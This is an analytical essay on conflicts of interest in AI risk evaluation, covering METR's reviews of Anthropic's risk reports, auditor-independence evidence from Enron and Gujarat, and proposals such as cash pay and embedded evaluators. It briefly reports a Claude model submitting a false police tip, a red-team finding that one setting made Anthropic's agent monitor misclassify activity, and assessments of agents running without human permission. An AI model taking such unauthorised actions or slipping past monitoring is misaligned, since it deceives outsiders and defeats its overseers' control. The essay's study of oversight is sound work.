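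In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees clearly see the danger. However, asking governments to restrain the whole industry is easier than telling one's own manager that a particular model should not be released, and signing the letter doesn't show how an employee would judge that model.

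*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safe to release, and that some think training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. This is the best evidence against any claim that AI staff in general fail to notice danger. It is less informative about official risk assessments, because the people who talk to reporters may not be the people who write them. In the Enron case, Andersen signed the accounts even though one of its partners, Carl Bass, had seen the problem with them.

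### Selective hiring and the limits of the term

A company could also reach lenient judgments without motivated blindness in any of its employees. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a blog post, suggests several ways this could happen without anyone planning it. The company might hire people who see little risk or are too shy to object, and promote the "right" ones. It might set up decision processes that favour certain views, or give safety teams resources only in proportion to how much they help the bottom line. Employees might sort themselves into teams by belief, and those teams might rarely talk to each other. The post presents these mechanisms as possibilities and does not claim that they are what mainly drives real AI companies.

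Coxon's resignation is a small example of such sorting, because losing a worried researcher made Anthropic's staff slightly less worried on average without anyone there overlooking anything. A researcher could test for selection and blindness separately by asking people with job offers from a company about risk, then asking them the same questions a year later. If selection explains the difference, those who join will already be less worried than those who turn the job down. If the job itself changes their judgment, those who join will become less worried after they arrive, although this could also happen because insiders learn reassuring facts.

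Another objection, which is largely right, is that "motivated blindness" is the wrong term, because in the narrow sense it requires someone else's misconduct. A risk evaluator who underestimates what a model could do has made a poor forecast, and perhaps nobody has behaved badly. Most of what evaluators do is weigh uncertain evidence, and "motivated reasoning" describes a slanted result better. Harvard Magazine's account uses a broader sense of motivated blindness that covers "inconvenient data" as well as wrongdoing, but that sense is hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning. The narrow sense would fit an evaluator who fails to notice that a colleague has skipped a required test, or that a system card (the document in which a company reports a model's tests and safety findings) is misleading.

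### Comparing insiders with outsiders

If insiders lean towards "safe enough", outsiders who see the same evidence should be stricter. Several comparisons are relevant, but none isolates the effect of motive, because insiders and outsiders also differ in knowledge, training and when they looked at the evidence.

The most useful example concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was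 just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and judged that the August report understated the acceleration.

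Motivated blindness describes this episode poorly, because Anthropic's staff had noticed the possibility and written it down. The public version was more reassuring than the private one, which is a fault in reporting. The reason the central estimate fell just below the threshold is less clear. Estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so honest analysts could put the central estimate on either side of the threshold, but a very small bias would also be enough to move it from 2.03 to 1.97.

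There are good innocent explanations. METR kept working until late October, by which time newer unreleased models had made a lasting change in the trend look more likely. Outsiders had also guessed too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. These outsiders had less information than Anthropic, but they had no Anthropic model to release and were still further from METR's eventual answer than Anthropic was.

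Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In an amended securities filing of November 10, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

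METR had also criticised Anthropic's February report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, which presumably made its model look less capable, and it thought the survey was weak evidence about risk (METR, 2026). METR still agreed, partly because of later evidence, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. One miscounted answer could easily be an accident, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the report (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). A long run of errors that nearly all favoured the company would be much stronger evidence of bias.

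METR is not a perfectly independent comparison either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this October review of another part of the August report, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

Some of Anthropic's judgments have become less favourable to the company. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting against their makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information. A strong bias towards reassurance would make such disclosures less likely, but a weaker one could still affect how the company interprets what it discloses.

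Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared generative AI papers from five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. About 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk areas of real-world use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that directs attention to speculative future catastrophes. If they are right about the ideology, worry about AI may itself have drawn researchers away from the harms of products already on sale.

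The difference is small and uneven. Companies published 9 papers on medical uses and universities published 53, after an adjustment for shared authorship. Companies published 24 papers on hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies, and universities published 28, although universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Companies therefore gave a larger share of their papers to an embarrassing fault in their own products, perhaps because customers complain about it. Universities may study medicine more because many have medical schools. The counts also leave out unpublished company research, and a company that doesn't study a problem may still have noticed it.

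Ordinary inattention may explain a case from the summer of 2026. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026). Anthropic disclosed the case in October along with other unintended actions by its models, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AI agents produce far more activity than people can read, so perhaps nobody had looked at the record of the tip. If so, the delay didn't happen because someone with something to lose looked at the tip and failed to see the problem. Self-interest could still have affected how much the company spent on monitoring. One could check this by comparing how quickly it detects errors that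 harm outsiders with how quickly it detects errors that are equally hard to spot but cost it money.

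## Who should judge an AI company's risks, and who should pay them

Penalties, ethics codes and disclosure rules mostly assume that people know when their judgment is slanted. A risk evaluator with motivated blindness could sign an ethics code sincerely and then break it without noticing. Whistleblower protection does not help with problems that nobody has noticed. Changing who hires, pays and dismisses the evaluator takes away some of the evaluator's reason to hope for a particular answer. This should reduce both deliberate dishonesty and unconscious bias, so nobody has to work out which is the problem before trying it.

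### Why disclosing a conflict may not help

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest is easy and lets people allow for it, but it can also make the advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effect of disclosure with jars of coins. Volunteers saw each jar briefly from a distance and estimated its value, with help from advisers who could inspect it closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if the volunteers did not know this, and about $24 if they did. Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

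Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel it is fair to exaggerate to someone who has been warned, or may exaggerate more to offset the scepticism they expect. In both explanations, the advisers seem to know roughly what they are doing, so the experiment isn't really a test of motivated blindness. Disclosing an unconscious bias has a simpler problem. If a system card stated that the company's testers own its shares, neither readers nor the testers would know how far to adjust the results.

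Disclosure had better results in later experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it often turned it down, and their advice improved. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure can also make advice less biased in professions with a clear norm of putting clients first. So disclosure may work best on people who can still avoid the conflict. An AI company could apply this by letting its risk evaluators choose to be paid in shares or cash, and publishing how many chose each.

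### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on changing who hires and pays the judge comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required many polluting plants to submit yearly audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, run with the state regulator. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

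Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary from plant to plant), and the dirtiest plants cut it most. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment about coins, because these were working auditors and the plants responded.

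But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. The difference matters for motivated blindness because random assignment and central payment remove a reason to please the plant, whether or not the auditor is aware of it, while the threat of a repeat measurement mainly deters auditors who know their figures are wrong.

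The auditors in Gujarat probably knew when their reports were false. Some of them worked for plants in both groups of the experiment, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them. An auditor is unlikely to have been unaware of misreporting at one factory while reporting accurately at another in the same season. The experiment therefore supports the remedy better than it supports Bazerman's theory that auditors misreport because of unconscious bias.

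AI companies could copy parts of the design. A public body could assign evaluators to companies at random, pay them from a levy on the industry and have someone else repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating tests would work for questions with definite answers, such as whether a safety filter was on, but it couldn't verify a forecast that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Random assignment would also achieve little if only a handful of organisations could do the evaluations.

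### Paying evaluators in cash

A proposal from 2024 would keep evaluators inside the company but pay them in cash instead of shares. Shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so evaluators who hold them could lose huge sums by warning of a danger.

The most interesting objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is that colleagues have good reason to believe an evaluator who says "stop" despite standing to lose money. They may also trust someone paid much as they are more than someone who seems to belong to a rival camp of safety advocates. Defenders of cash pay reply that a company should act on the estimate of risk, ideally under rules set in advance, and that a risk process is broken if its outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. That is true, but real companies may well have broken processes. The person who raised the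 objection accepted this and still favoured cash.

The objection also leaves out evaluators who say nothing. Owning shares makes an evaluator's warning more credible, but it also gives them a reason to stay quiet, so their silence is less reassuring. Companies release most of their models without any evaluator demanding a halt, so it is usually more important to know how far to trust an evaluator who raises no alarm.

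Cost is a weaker objection to paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. One critic put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take roughly another $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk, so paying only them in cash would cost much less. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, and paying a few testers in cash would not change the financial stake of the leaders who make the final decision.

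Other suggestions also have problems. One is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then award a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings, and evaluators who were short of money would be easy to influence. Another is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This removes the reward for a reckless success, but its holders would still hope the company's models were safe. Some employees plan to give their shares to charity, which makes the motive less selfish, but they would still want the shares to be worth a lot.

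Paying evaluators in cash would remove their stake in the share price but not their loyalty to the company. The hired advisers in the 2010 experiments favoured their own side even when paid a flat fee. An evaluator on a cash salary still has the same manager, friends at work and hope of promotion. Cash pay is worth trying because it is simple and the sums are large, but it would probably leave a good deal of bias in place.

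### Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

Outside reviewers can notice things that insiders let pass. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic followed up only with the five who did not at first answer "unlikely". METR thought this could push answers towards lower risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. A well-meaning company could easily make the mistake of asking only the worried employees to reconsider.

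AI companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appear across different companies' system cards, and in some cases a developer funds the organisation that helps evaluate its models. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and they count every evaluation equally, though one thorough outside test may matter more than several quick internal ones.

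Auditors face pressure because clients can dismiss them, hire their staff and buy other services from them. Outside evaluators face a version of each pressure, starting with their dependence on developers for access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice the developer decides which times and depths those are. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who upsets a developer might reasonably fear getting even less time with the next model.

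METR has been unusually open about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, and could have that information redacted. METR says that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the assessment and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR made these compromises knowingly, so they aren't motivated blindness, but an evaluator that makes them for years could come to see them as normal.

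Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small pool. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, and that pay at those companies has been "skyrocketing". A researcher who hopes to work at a company next year has some reason not to annoy it.

The evaluator METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It was previously open to donations from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half its funding. It still uses large amounts of free model access from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Losing free access would presumably hurt METR, which could pay for some of it but could not buy access to unreleased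 models.

Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay the market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules are sensible, and the last deals directly with shares, but they don't remove the hope of repeat business. Arthur Andersen wanted to keep Enron as a client even without a bonus for each clean opinion.

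In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose stronger safeguards. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that has supervised US company auditors since the Enron era. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and an appendix covers the risks of having the audited company pay and the alternatives. If AI auditing works as auditing did in Gujarat, changing how auditors are paid is one of the most important parts of the plan. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, so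 they too have an interest in how auditors are paid.

A voluntary standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says the standard covers independence, access and transparency, and that METR staff contributed to it. Its access rule calls for enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. An evaluator can cite the standard when a developer's terms fall short, but must still be willing to refuse the work.

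### Judges the company does not choose

A law requiring an outside audit doesn't necessarily make the auditor independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, either approach would recreate the arrangement that Bazerman and his co-authors criticised in accounting.

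The European Commission is a clearer alternative, because no developer can dismiss it. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). Draft rules would also give it access to model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make a model work) and the computers that host a model, at every level available to the company's own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. Its access would then not depend on the developer's discretion. The Commission still needs expertise, though, and buys some of it from METR, which has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

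Dario Amodei has proposed placing outsiders inside AI companies. Anthropic's risk reports and system cards run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside labs. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can, but that isn't a reason to think embedded evaluators would be bad at their job.

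Early trials suggest that outside evaluators would find weaknesses. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in another three-week test.

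A law could protect embedded evaluators better than a promise. Amodei said in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, but a company can usually withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators present continuously, which makes sense when models change every few weeks, but people who share an office for a year may come to think of themselves as one team. Auditors' long relationships with clients seem to have made financial audits worse. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

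Independent judgment also has to affect what the company does. Andersen's standards group reached the right answer about Enron, but the firm overrode it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports and take serious unresolved concerns to the board, and then to a government body if the company's own governance fails. The Commission can go further by restricting a model.

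### What independence costs

Insiders usually know a developer's models best, so excluding everyone with a connection to the developer could remove many of the people who understand them. Waiting periods make this worse, because a researcher may not want to take an evaluator job that rules out others for a year. For one year after certain senior bank examiners leave their agency, US law bars them from paid work for banks they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods for AI evaluators mainly to stop them taking secrets to a developer's competitors. To guard against bias, the waiting periods would also have to cover jobs at the evaluated company.

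While access remains voluntary, more independent evaluators may also get less of it. A company that invites tough evaluators risks embarrassment and lawsuits that a rival can avoid by inviting nobody. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, for example, a federal court ordered it to hand over a security consultant's report. Developers may therefore prefer a friendly evaluator or a narrow test. Requiring outside evaluation for all large developers would remove much of this competitive disadvantage.

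Outside evaluation also puts a developer's secrets at risk. An evaluator who works with several developers could leak one company's methods to another, and attackers can target the evaluator instead of the developer. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic monitoring of its systems and security tests at least once a year. An evaluator can reduce the risk further by working on the developer's premises and computers, but this gives the developer more control over what the evaluator can see and take away.

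Outsiders can also be biased, toward overstating risk. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, and its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on catastrophic risks. Funders like that might lose interest if every result were reassuring. The mapping of system cards found that funding for outside evaluators comes from a small set of sources, so any bias those sources share could affect many evaluations at once. METR has agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from particular models was low, which is some evidence against a strong bias there. Regulators have mixed incentives. The public blames them more readily for a disaster than for delaying a useful product, which favours caution, but governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries. A wider range of funders would help, as would giving the same evidence to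 two evaluators with different backers and publishing both answers.
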